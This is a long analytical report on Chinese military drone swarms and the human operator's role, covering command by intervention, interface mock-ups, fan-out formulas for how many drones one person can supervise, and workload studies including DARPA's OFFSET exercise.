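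Commanders and their staffs are largely responsible for judging strategy and planning objectives, and they can do much of this before launch. But surprises happen while the drones are flying. If a road that should carry tanks turns out to be full of refugees, the operator may have to redirect dozens of drones within a minute or two. When each operator controls many drones, fewer people are available during surprises, which is when the authors say people are most needed.

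Many drones can also be effective without forming a true swarm. In *当无人机拥有群体智能,会有怎样的作战优势?*, Zhang Yan and Wang Le discuss US Navy simulations in which eight drones attacked a ship with the Aegis air-defence system. On average, 2.8 of them got past the defences. Zhang and Wang call these drones a "pseudo-swarm" because people on the ground fly them separately and they share no information. The result supports using many drones, but not giving them all to one operator.

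### How cheap and how small?

The cost argument predates Atlas. In *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考* (2019), Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin, of the PLA's Unit 66133, described swarms as large numbers of cheap small or micro drones. They thought large, expensive drones were increasingly limited against modern air defences, and wanted launch tubes that could quickly fill an area with small ones. Zhou, Guo and Li add that the defender either spends a costly missile on a cheap drone or risks losing something important.

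Cheap drones encourage militaries to assign more drones to each operator, because a commander who can afford to lose a drone has less reason to give it its own pilot. The smallest Atlas drones weigh about 10 kilograms, and Huanqiu describes low cost as their main feature. But Zhang and Dong (2025), in *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, think a swarm for a war against an advanced military must be able to fight at long range, and they propose folding-wing aircraft of more than 150 kilograms, launched from boxes. These would still be low-cost by military standards, but a military would probably get fewer of them for the same budget, so it would save fewer pilots and each lost aircraft would matter more.

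### Fewer casualties and a force led by machines

Zhou and his co-authors describe drone warfare as "low cost, zero casualties, high returns". The "zero" covers only the side using the drones, and even then it is an exaggeration, since launch crews and operators can come under fire. Most of the reduction in casualties comes from taking the pilot out of the aircraft, which one-to-one control already does. Having each operator control more drones helps further by leaving fewer operators within reach of enemy weapons.

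In *“蜂群”作战,该怎么看怎么办?* (2017), Yan Qingfeng wrote that swarms carry little political risk and that the threshold for deciding to use them is low, because the user risks no casualties. Yan presents this as an advantage, but it is a concern for anyone worried about how wars start, because the prospect of losing soldiers is one of the things that makes leaders hesitate.

Some Chinese writers want to go beyond smaller crews and rebuild a human-centered force around unmanned machines, with people in support. Instead of, say, scouting ahead of a tank company, drones would find and attack the enemy while a few soldiers set their tasks and kept them supplied. *关注无人精确毁伤作战* (*PLA Daily*, October 29, 2026) comes close to this view. It describes the traditional human-led way of finding and destroying targets as poorly suited to fast, intense combat, and calls precision strikes by unmanned platforms an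 "inevitable choice" for high-end war.

Other PLA experts are more cautious. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology whom Ditter cites, wrote in 2023 that unmanned forces would work alongside crewed ones without making them obsolete. Wu does want algorithms to take over processing large amounts of information, which he thinks would give swarms abilities beyond a human operator's. In 2024, specialists from the Academy of Military Sciences warned that unmanned equipment was not yet ready to replace most soldiers on a battlefield. A force led by machines is therefore an ambition of some PLA writers, and there is no sign of a settled timetable for it.

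### What Chinese writers take from Ukraine

*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces how Chinese analysts learn from the drone war in Ukraine. Lee and Bondar examined more than 90 Chinese sources, according to Militarnyi's *China Is Adapting Its Military for Future Warfare, Drawing Lessons From Ukraine* (2026). Chinese experts describe new tactics within four months, but the PLA takes at least a year to bring them into its doctrine and practice. Lee and Bondar identify the PLA's main limitations as its lack of combat experience and its rigid, centralized command structure.

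Several of the Chinese arguments for quantity refer to Ukraine. Zhou, Guo and Li cite FPV drones destroying heavy armour in large numbers. A 2023 article in the Chinese magazine *Small Arms*, also in Ditter's survey, attributes Ukraine's successes against Russian infantry mainly to large numbers of small reconnaissance drones and modified attack drones. Yet the FPV pilots in this war have mostly flown one drone at a time. The war shows that an army can use drones on a huge scale this way if it trains enough pilots and spreads the flights over time, but it offers much less evidence about whether one person can direct a hundred drones.

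A war over Taiwan would make drone pilots harder to supply. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) found that the PLA relies heavily on drones in simulated Taiwan Strait scenarios, including for precision airdrops in support of an amphibious landing. Every pilot who crossed with the landing force would take up space on a ship and need protection ashore. Pilots who stayed behind would need links that worked across the strait despite jamming. Using fewer operators would reduce the demand for ship space and protection, but any who stayed behind would still need those links.

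The war in Ukraine has also made drone operators a target. Defense One (2024) reported a PLA proposal to attack enemy operators with a combination of conventional firepower and portable electronic-warfare devices. Russia already does something similar. According to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, Russia's Rubicon drone units concentrate on Ukrainian drone control centres, which Russia considers the key to Ukraine's tactical strength. The same analysis concludes that drones extend human capacity rather than replace it.

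### One operator to lose

Putting 96 drones under one person creates a single point of failure. Suppose an enemy strike has a 5 percent chance of killing any given operator, and that a drone without an operator is useless. The average loss is 4.8 drones whether there is one operator or one for each drone. But with a single operator there is a 5 percent chance of losing all 96 drones at once, compared with practically zero for 96 operators in separate places. The operators have to be spread out for this advantage to hold, because a single bomb could still disable every drone if they all sat in one bunker.

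An enemy can do as much damage by jamming a swarm's communications as by bombing. Zhang and Wang describe a centralized swarm in which a ground command centre acts as the brain and the drones do not communicate with each other. If the enemy cuts the link to the centre, the entire swarm loses its ability to fight.

Many Chinese writers prefer a decentralized swarm for this reason. Zhou and his co-authors contrast such a swarm, which has no leader to kill, with a wolf pack, which scatters when the lead wolf dies. Decentralization helps the drones keep flying and working together if the operator dies, but nobody may then be able to give them a new task or call off an attack. Adding a second operator in another vehicle would reduce the chance of losing every operator to 0.25 percent, if the risks were independent. It would also halve the ratio, to 48 drones per operator.

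## What does the operator do when no one flies each aircraft?

The one or two operators of a swarm do not steer the aircraft. A Chinese assessment from 2023 describes the change in three stages: people operate machines, people and machines coordinate, and machines act autonomously. The sergeant who checked his brigade's camouflage with a joystick was operating a machine. If he and the drones were coordinating, he might mark a wood on a map, let the drones search it, and send one back for a closer look at something odd. If the drones were acting autonomously, they would choose where to check and report only the flaws they found in the camouflage.

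A system can be at different stages for different tasks. Huanqiu's *有人/无人机如何协同作战*, an article on teams of crewed aircraft and drones, describes a basic arrangement in which a control station in the rear directs everything the drone does and the crewed aircraft only receives the drone's pictures. In a more advanced arrangement, the station still flies the drone, but the crew can receive authority to direct its sensors and control its weapons. Flying the drone and controlling its weapons are then separate jobs, so an army could automate the flying while a person kept control of the weapons.

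It is unclear how far the PLA has moved through these stages. In July 2026 Tu Yike, Song Keyang and Yang Zhibo reviewed foreign drones for *PLA Daily* in *当无人机拥有"智慧大脑"后*. They describe American drones that will plan their own routes, keep formation and carry out strikes after a pilot gives them only broad instructions. But they judge that autonomous control systems are still moving from "auxiliary combat tools" to "limited autonomous combat units", which would mean that even the leading militaries have not reached full autonomy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* calls the PLA's adoption of swarm tactics "uneven or even unverified in practice".

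### Command by intervention

Under what Chinese writers call "command by intervention", the unmanned elements act on their own and people step in when needed. The main difference from piloting is that a swarm's mission continues if its supervisor looks away, whereas a first-person-view drone's attack fails if the pilot lets go of the controls.

Whether the drones go on to strike without approval depends on how the system is set up. They could do everything else by themselves and then wait for permission. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes an American programme called CODE that worked roughly this way. The aircraft recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. A distracted supervisor delays the attack if the drones have to wait for an answer, but lets it happen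 if they don't.

Stepping in is also difficult, even for an operator with the authority to do it. If several drones mistake a bus for a missile launcher, then to stop them the operator has to notice the attack among everything else on the screen, recognize the mistake, and get an order to the drones before they hit the bus.

Operators can also intervene when they shouldn't. Scharre (2015) writes in *Commanding the Swarm* that operators will need to know when to correct the machines and when a correction would make the result worse. For example, three drones might leave a search pattern to relay radio signals around a hill. An operator who saw only the gap in the pattern might order them back and lose contact with the drones behind the hill. To avoid this, the operator needs to know why the drones moved as well as where they are.

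### One mission from planning to damage assessment

A March 2021 *PLA Daily* article on precision strikes in general divides a strike into finding and identifying the target, tracking it, striking it and assessing the effect, with command and control throughout. For a swarm, planning and launch have to come before these steps. *有人/无人机协同作战* (Zhang Honghong, Li Wenhua and colleagues, 2024) includes mission planning among the key technologies for teams of crewed aircraft and drones.

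Suppose one operator has 24 drones and must find and destroy three mobile radars in a valley. No Chinese source describes such a mission from start to finish, so the table combines accounts of several systems. Entries in ordinary type come from Chinese sources, and those in italics are inferences about what a working system would probably need.

| Step | What the operator enters | What the software decides | What returns to the screen | What the operator can still change |
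|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Starting state, desired end state and limits on the way | *A first division of the drones into groups* | *A proposed plan on a map* | *Everything* |
| Launch | Types of drone and their order | Formation and collision avoidance | The drones and the area they are in | *Whether the remaining drones launch* |
| Finding and identifying | *A new search area, or nothing* | Flight paths, and which object matches the target | Imagery and a designated target | *Whether to accept the target or look again* |
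| Tracking | Judgment about which targets matter most | Which drones search, track or wait in reserve | *Target positions and remaining drones* | *Priorities and the size of each group* |
| Strike | *Approval, unless someone gave it earlier* | Final approach to the target | The view from the attacking drone | *Whether to call off the attack, while the link works* |
| Damage assessment | *An order to strike again, move on or stop* | An estimate of the results | *Pictures from another drone* | *The next task for the surviving drones* |

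Every entry in the last column is in italics. Chinese sources contain much more about what swarms can do than about how a person would stop or redirect them.

The planning entry comes from the 2023 *PLA Daily* article on crewed and uncrewed teams, which says drones should work from a mission's initial and final states and the "process constraints" between them. In the valley, the initial state might be 24 drones in their launcher, and the final state might be three destroyed radars. The constraints might be to stay below the ridge, keep away from the village and finish within 40 minutes.

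The US Air Force had to get used to this kind of planning when it began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones. Someone asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones set their paths in the air. UNIDIR recounts that the planners had to shift from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", meaning an area in which the drones could fly anywhere. Drawing a box is much quicker than drawing 103 routes, but the operator has to think of every important limit in advance because a drone might go anywhere inside it.

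Orders given in words can also cause problems, because someone has to define the terms in advance. By 2020 experimental swarms could follow orders to go to an area, look for "red things" and form a protective boundary around them, but only after a programmer had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". They could not follow an order like "take that hill". Drones that exchange messages in ordinary language, like the ones Li Xuelong's group built, may make orders easier to phrase, but the software would still need a standard for what counts as a radar. If an engineer set that standard months before the mission, the engineer made part of the targeting decision, and the operator may not know exactly what was decided.

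The drones may also revise the plan after take-off. Zhang Dong, Wang Hongtao and colleagues (2022), in *固定翼无人机集群虚实结合半实物仿真系统的设计与实现*, built a test system that connects real equipment to simulated fixed-wing drones. The simulated side includes software for planning the swarm's mission, while the real side has flight-control computers, data links and a separate "intelligent planner". If a fielded swarm were divided in the same way, the operator would plan on the ground and the drones would replan in the air. The drones might then be following a different plan from the one the operator accepted, and the screen would have to show the differences clearly.

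Launching is the easiest step to interrupt. Atlas launches one drone every three seconds, so 24 drones take 69 seconds to leave one launcher. Thirty seconds after the first launch, 11 drones are in the air and 13 are still in their tubes. If the operator learns then that friendly troops have entered the valley, stopping the launcher keeps more than half the drones on the ground.

Once the drones are searching, the operator's ability to check a possible target depends on how the software presents it. Tu, Song and Yang cite a report of Russian tests in which drones checked a target's infrared and radar signatures against each other before attacking, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians. They also warn about "black box" software, which shows commanders its conclusions but not the reasons for them. If the screen shows only a box marked "radar, 91 percent", the operator has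 no way to check it. If it also shows the infrared picture, the operator might notice that the "radar" is a lorry carrying a generator. The Atlas film includes a screen with a designated target, but CCTV's shot list doesn't specify whether supporting evidence appears with it.

During tracking, the human task that Chinese writers describe most clearly is deciding which targets matter. According to the 2021 *PLA Daily* article, machines will sort huge amounts of sensor data and open-source material, and combining the results with human thinking and experience should reveal the core of the enemy's command system and its key targets. In the valley, the software might locate all three radars, while the operator knows that one guides the missiles threatening tomorrow's flights and should be hit first.

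The steps can also overlap, so the work would be less orderly than the table makes it look. The university swarm of January 2026 can scout and strike several targets at the same time, according to OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones*. The operator in the valley might have to assess the damage to one radar while drones are diving at another and the software is prompting them about a third.

Once a drone has begun its dive, the operator has little time to call it off. At 45 metres per second, a drone 900 metres from its target hits it in 20 seconds, and the video delay, the operator's reaction and the return signal use up part of that time. It is unclear whether Atlas accepts an order to break off during the dive.

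If jamming cuts the link, the drone follows a setting that someone has to choose before launch. That setting may be the most consequential one in the mission, because it applies when the operator can't correct it.

Assessing the damage requires a drone that is still flying. A one-way attack drone destroys its own camera on impact, so its last picture shows the target just before the hit. If all 24 drones dived at targets, the operator would have no picture of the result. The operator therefore has to hold back at least one scout. Feihong says its upgraded Hongshan system will assess strike results with software, but software can make mistakes here too. It could count a burning decoy as a destroyed radar, or send another drone at a wreck that medics have since reached.

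Tu, Song and Yang describe a more advanced form of autonomy in which a drone finds a target, decides, strikes and confirms the result without waiting for orders. The operator might then do nothing between launch and the final report. They present this as a future possibility and warn that a mistake by the algorithm could be disastrous.

### How the drones coordinate changes the job

Scharre distinguishes four ways for a swarm to coordinate: under a central planner, through a hierarchy, by consensus, or by emergent coordination, in which each drone reacts to the others. These methods place different demands on the operator. Suppose the operator wants a closer look at a barn halfway through the mission in the valley.

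Under central control, every drone reports to a central planner, which assigns its task. The screen can therefore show what drone 7 is doing, and the operator can have the planner send it to the barn. UNIDIR considers this arrangement fairly predictable but slow, because it may need frequent human commands and the planner has to turn each one into separate instructions. It also needs links that can carry a lot of data. If the enemy destroys the drone acting as planner, another can take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number. The operator then has to know about the change and whether the new planner received the last order.

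In a hierarchy, the operator deals mainly with squad leaders. If the 24 drones form four squads of six, the operator addresses four leaders, and the leader nearest the barn can send a member of its squad. The operator has less to watch, but orders take longer to spread as the swarm grows. An expert UNIDIR interviewed thought hierarchies worked particularly well for small groups. Atlas's separate groups for sealing off an area, searching and waiting in reserve would fit a hierarchy, though the published accounts don't mention squad leaders.

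Under consensus, the drones vote or bid for tasks. The operator asks for a look at the barn and may set conditions, such as a working camera and 15 minutes of battery, and the drones decide which of them goes. An operator who dislikes the result changes the task or the conditions. Attacks can work in the same way. In UNIDIR's example, a person chooses the target and authorizes the swarm as a whole without knowing which drone will attack, and the drones then choose the attacker by distance and payload. Xiang Xiaojia's phrase "autonomous negotiation" suggests that the university's swarm uses some form of consensus, but a phrase from a television interview is weak evidence.

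Emergent coordination gives the operator the least direct control. No drone has an assigned task, and the swarm's behaviour arises from the drones' many small reactions, as in a flock of birds. The operator can mainly set goals and limits, such as the search area, the time to stop and the places to avoid. Scharre suggests marking targets as attractive and threats as repellent. To inspect the barn, the operator would mark it as attractive and wait to see whether a drone went there. Even engineers who know how each drone works may be unable to predict what the swarm will do.

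Engineers can recover some predictability by giving every drone a fixed library of behaviours, such as "search", "surround" and "return". The operator then chooses which one the swarm carries out. This approach is easier to learn and predict, but it helps little in situations nobody prepared for. If the library has no behaviour for "wait until the ambulance has left", for example, the operator has to choose something close, perhaps "return".

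These differences make the phrase "one person controls 200 drones" harder to interpret. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes true swarms from groups under "one-to-many" control and groups that follow a leader, because such groups can't adapt all at once when something unexpected happens. By that standard, the 200 drones are less of a swarm if one person controls them more fully.

UNIDIR compared several control designs and found none that combined predictability, speed, resilience and ease of influence. It suggests that resilience and speed may matter most in a mass attack on air defences, while predictability may matter more against soft targets. A military that bought swarms for mass attacks would therefore tend to get a design that gives the operator less influence, and it might later want to use the same swarm near a town.

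A swarm can also change how it coordinates during a mission. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use a good link when it had one and switch to decentralized decisions when it didn't. In the valley, the operator might start by directing individual drones, but once the enemy began jamming, the drones would have only the goals and limits they had already been given. If the operator had relied on live control to keep them away from the village and hadn't entered it as a limit, the operator couldn't add that limit after the switch.

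When the work is too much for one person, Scharre suggests dividing the swarm or the job. If the job is divided, one person could monitor the drones' condition, another could set goals and a third could approve the use of force. Those three people would be a sensible crew for the valley, but the arrangement would no longer be one-controls-many.

### A Chinese mock-up of the operator's screen

The most detailed Chinese account of what the operator might see is *Prototyping of UAV swarm control software* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), published in the aerospace journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. Wang and colleagues wanted to replace control systems that they considered inflexible and poorly suited to different kinds of drone. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts about what such software needed, and used the answers to draw a rough mock-up of the screens.

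The mock-up has an AI module and a structure for planning missions with large swarms of mixed drones. Both fit the move from piloting to supervision, because mission planning replaces the flying done at a conventional control station. Evaluators then checked the mock-up against a list of usability principles, a method called heuristic evaluation. Overall satisfaction was 89 percent.

The evaluation also found four weaknesses, with these scores:

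| Feature | Score | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of alarms | 3.67 | Moderate | Alarms do not stand out enough |
| Control over feedback | 4.00 | Minor | Users cannot choose how much information they see, or which |
| Layout | 4.17 | Minor | The layout is fixed, and status and navigation information is hard to notice |
| Error prevention | 4.17 | Minor | There are few safeguards, and they are not prominent |

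Alarms had the lowest score, which matters a great deal for command by intervention because an operator who is supposed to step in only when needed has to be alerted to the need. A pilot whose drone starts to veer off will usually see it in the picture, but someone supervising 96 drones may learn of a problem only from an alarm. The mock-up's weak error prevention makes this worse. Its only safeguards against mistakes were the AI module and the alarm bar, so an operator who overlooked the bar would also miss much of the protection against a wrong setting.

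Wang and colleagues propose sensible fixes. Alarms could be audible as well as visual, and the software could block a dangerous setting before it takes effect. They also suggest a display that adapts to the operator's condition. That might help someone who is tired, but if the layout changed during an attack, it could also hide something the operator was looking for.

The 89 percent reflects the evaluators' judgment of a design, based on rough screens with no real swarm behind them, so it can't show whether an operator would notice a failing drone in time or catch the AI module recommending the wrong target. People can like a screen and still perform badly with it. The panel may also have been small. If the evaluators gave whole-number scores, an average of 4.17 requires at least six scores, and six would also fit the other averages in the table.

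A more informative test would have soldiers use working software for several hours and plant, say, ten faults in the mission, including a misidentified target and a lost link. The researchers would record how many faults the soldiers noticed, how long they took to notice them, and how often they interrupted drones that were acting correctly, and would give these results more weight than the soldiers' satisfaction.

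Wang Jingyu, Jiang Ping and colleagues (2025) write in *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计* that combat trials are an important way to check how effective a swarm is, but are expensive and slow. They propose a mathematical method for planning trials of reconnaissance and strike missions, which balances a trial's reliability against its cost. Most of the researchers work at the National University of Defense Technology, which tested the swarm of more than 200 drones.

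Even with enough money, researchers would have to agree on what to measure. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the testing of unmanned swarms and found unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. A test system like the one Zhang Dong and colleagues built could be a cheaper place to start. It already combines real data links with simulated aircraft, so no drones would be lost. Researchers could seat an operator at the planning software, jam the link and record what the operator does next.

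## How many drones can one person supervise?

"Fan-out" is robotics researchers' term for the number of robots one person can manage before performance falls. It depends on two lengths of time, both used in Olsen and Goodrich's early account of the idea, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. The neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring its performance back up.

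### Seven drones, or four

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. Each drone goes through this cycle every 140 seconds. The operator can fit seven 20-second visits into 140 seconds, and can therefore manage seven drones. In general:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the drone that the operator is attending to while the other six fly alone.

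This only works if the drones take turns. In practice two of them may need help at the same moment, or the operator may not notice that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each interaction also involves 20 seconds of waiting, the operator in the example can manage 120/40 + 1 = 4 drones instead of 7.

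The second formula counts a drone's waiting time as if it used up the operator's attention. This somewhat overstates the demand on the operator, who may be helping another drone in that time, but the waiting drone is still performing badly. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many drones a person could control.

In a simulation, one operator supervised four independent drones. Counting the time drones spent waiting for help lowered the estimated number one person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The estimate still fell by 36 percent under "management by exception", in which the software acts unless a person objects. This is close to what Chinese writers call command by intervention. Automation shortens the queue of drones waiting for help, but the operator still has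 to notice when to step in.

An operator's trust in the drones also affects how many one person can supervise. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and they attribute the shortfall to the difference between these two times. If the drone in the example can fly alone for 120 seconds but a nervous operator checks it every 60, the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. An operator who trusts the drone too much checks it too late, and it performs badly until then.

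The formula can also be used to calculate how long each drone must fly unattended. If one person manages 96 drones and spends five seconds on each, every drone must fly unattended for 475 seconds, or almost eight minutes, while the operator deals with the other 95. At 45 metres per second, a drone covers more than 21 kilometres in that time. With 200 drones, the unattended time rises to 995 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

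Even these figures hold only if the operator never pauses. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. To stay within that limit with 96 drones, the operator would have to leave each one alone for more than 11 minutes.

A drone can have a long neglect time without being very capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next point where it needs instructions. Lowering the standard for acceptable performance has the same effect. An operator can ignore a circling drone until its battery runs low if it only has to stay in the air, but may have to check much sooner if it has to search the correct side of a valley. A fan-out figure therefore means little without a description of the task and the standard.

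### One order for many drones

The fan-out formula assumes that the robots work independently and that the operator must attend to each one separately. A swarm avoids this limit because the operator can give one order to a whole group. Marking a wood on the map and ordering a search might take 20 seconds, whether four drones or 40 carry out the order.

Giving separate 20-second orders to 96 drones would take 32 minutes, while giving one order to each of three groups would take a minute. With group orders, the work grows with the number of groups rather than the number of drones. An operator who could manage seven independent drones might instead manage seven groups of 14, or 98 drones. An ordinary operator could therefore reach Atlas's ratio of 96 to one if the software were good enough that a group of 14 needed no more attention than a single drone. The drones would have to avoid collisions,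 share out the work and fill gaps by themselves.

Researchers call this goal "scale invariance". Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, explain that an interface can approach it by hiding the details of individual drones, for example behind a heat map. They add that operators often still need to deal with individual drones, for instance to diagnose a fault.

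The old limit returns in such cases. An operator with seven groups already has 140 seconds of work in every 140-second cycle. Five drone faults that take 20 seconds each to sort out add another 100 seconds. If every group splits in two to follow different targets, the work doubles. If 30 drones each send back a picture of a different vehicle, the operator has 30 pictures to look at, however few groups the drones belong to. The operator can use one group order to keep all 30 drones watching, but still has to check the pictures to find out which vehicle is an ambulance.

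*GURU*, a November 2026 paper on automating complex engineering and operations, similarly argues that a person entering commands one at a time can't keep choosing routes, resolving collisions, assigning objectives and repairing radio links for every aircraft in a team before the situation changes again. Its design gives these tasks to a hierarchy of software. The operator can still inspect any one aircraft closely, though not all of them at once, to see what it observes, where it is going and which messages it has received.

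### Chinese experiments with up to four vehicles

Chinese researchers have studied the operator's workload with far fewer drones than the publicized swarms contain. In 2015, engineers at the National University of Defense Technology, which later tested the swarm of more than 200, published a study that simulated both four drones and the one operator supervising them. They examined how the division of work between person and software would affect how long drones queued for a decision and how much of the time the operator was busy.

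| Who does the work | Average wait in the queue | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator makes all decisions | 35 seconds | 60 percent of the time |
| The software makes all decisions | 1.1 seconds | 23 percent |
| The division changes with the workload | 13 seconds | 49 percent |

Requests arrive in bunches, so drones in the first row waited more than half a minute even though the operator was free 40 percent of the time. Adding a 35-second wait to the earlier example would bring the fan-out down to three.

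The engineers preferred the third arrangement, even though full automation gave the shortest queue. They argued that an operator with too little to do loses track of what the drones are doing and then takes longer to notice problems. That is plausible, and Cummings and Mitchell also warn of boredom and complacency. But the simulation measured only the queue and the operator's busy time, so it can't show how quickly a bored operator would notice a failing drone.

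Engineers at a Xi'an computing institute of AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, built an interface that combines a touch screen, hand gestures and speech. If the software can't tell which of two orders the operator meant, it offers both and marks them as uncertain. Ten adults aged 22 to 35 trained for two hours and then steered one to four simulated drones around bad air, no-fly zones and moving objects.

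With a single drone, the touch screen alone was fastest, at 1.05 seconds compared with 1.6 for the combined interface. With four drones, touch was slowest at 4.5 seconds, followed by gestures at 4, speech at 3.8 and the combined interface at 3. Accuracy fell as drones were added, and with four drones the combined interface was only slightly more accurate than touch, at 89.85 percent compared with 89.01. The engineers concluded that one operator could control more than four drones with the combined interface, but they published no results for more than four. The task was also short-term avoidance, which a modern swarm is supposed to handle without the operator.

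*Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance* (Huang, Alqatami and Zhang, 2024) describes an experiment at Tsinghua University in Beijing in which 16 students searched simulated six-room houses with two, three or four vehicles. Some of the vehicles flew and others drove. The students used a mouse to send them to numbered positions, looked at the pictures that came back, and marked on a paper map the colour and letter of each cube they found. Every student tried four combinations of vehicles, with four cubes to find in some houses and eight in others.

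Adding vehicles did not speed up the search. With eight cubes, the students took an average of 175 seconds using two vehicles and 210 seconds using four. This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that more vehicles slowed the students down, but doubling the number of vehicles should have made the search much faster if the students could have used them well. The vehicles' utilization rate fell from 76 to 54 percent, and the students' rating of mental demand rose from 62.5 to 75.5 out of 100, both statistically significant changes. The students recognized more than 90 percent of the cubes in every condition.

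Huang and colleagues think the students lost time switching between aerial and ground views. The bottleneck seems to have been looking at pictures and fitting them together, and more vehicles only added more pictures. Perfect collision avoidance would not help with this. Trained soldiers might do better, though, since the students had only a few practice runs.

Two studies from 2025 looked at the interface. The first, *Assessing optimal interaction for a cooperative operation interface of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published in a Chinese engineering journal, compared button presses with touch gestures, speech, and gestures and speech combined. Participants did nine tasks, such as checking whether a drone had reached its area, moving the weapon information window, and closing a drone's payload window. Gestures and speech did significantly better than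 buttons. The combination was best for switching between windows, while gestures alone were best for moving and closing them. Faster window handling shortens the interaction time, but when the operator has to think about what a window shows, the thinking takes longer than the handling.

The other study concerned how much information the screen should show. In *Evaluation of Intelligent Auxiliary Information Presentation Mode for Collaborative Flight Formation*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) at Beihang University in Beijing compared four displays in a simulated formation. The displays differed in how much information they showed and how dynamically they presented it. The researchers started from the premise that combining information from many sources on a crewed aircraft's screens often overloads people and leaves them less aware of the situation.

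### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The closest comparison with the Chinese ratios comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that tested large swarms of small drones and wheeled robots in mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

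The commander worked in a building without a view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The commander gave orders in the same way to real robots and to those that existed only in software. Before each mission the team wrote a plan divided into phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. On November 17, with 125 virtual vehicles available, the commander used three signals in about a minute to send vehicles to the west, east and centre of the town.

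Beyond the plan, the commander could order "tactics", such as surveying a building. The commander could pick the robots for a tactic one by one, name a labelled group, or let the software pick suitable robots nearby. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

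To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commanders with sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. An algorithm turned the readings into a score every five seconds, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3 percent of usable scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level. The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

The overload behind the 3 percent figure was concentrated at busy moments. On November 16, the team tried to get all 91 real vehicles moving at once while important visitors watched, and the commander was overloaded for 16 percent of the first 35 minutes. Four minutes of overload would matter much more in combat than in an exercise, because a drone flying at 45 metres per second covers about 11 kilometres in that time.

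The evidence for "100 robots" is narrower than the title suggests. In those first 35 minutes, the commander launched 74 different real vehicles. The count for the shift reached 103 only after the team added 30 virtual ones. That count includes every vehicle launched during the shift, so fewer were active at any one time. In the largest deployment, with 140 real and 50 virtual vehicles, two commanders divided the town and launched 110.

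The number of vehicles was also a poor guide to the commander's workload. The table covers nine of the shifts with a single commander.

| Vehicles available | Commander | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 26 virtual | First | 9.5 percent |
| 26 virtual | Second | None |
| 27 real | Second | 2.3 percent |
| 31 real | First | None |
| 80 virtual | First | 0.9 percent |
| 55 real, 25 virtual | Second | 3.3 percent |
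| 17 virtual, later 93 | First | None |
| 74 real, 20 virtual | First | 2.2 percent |
| 91 real, later also 30 virtual | Second | 7.7 percent |

The first commander's share of overload was highest with 26 virtual vehicles and zero later the same day with up to 93. This is what one would expect if the commander mostly gave orders to groups. But the missions differed between shifts, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of vehicles.

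The commander's workload seems to have depended more on what he or she had to do for individual robots than on how many there were. The longest overload came on November 17, during a network failure, when the team had restarted the system with only 30 virtual vehicles and orders were not getting through. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles carrying out tasks, and the workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

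Both commanders complained about having to pick robots one by one. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said without automatic selection they were "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything larger. In one shift, the first commander had to pick virtual drones out of a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a wrong choice could endanger the safety crew. The commander said the team was "flying blind" on another occasion, when it kept giving orders while position reports were arriving half a minute or more late.

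The workload scores have several limitations. Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system, so a newly trained soldier would probably have found the job harder. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual workload with average values from a model of a person supervising one aircraft, which could easily be too low for someone watching a hundred robots. On the other hand, stress seems to have pushed the estimates of physical workload too high. The commanders' own workload ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's.

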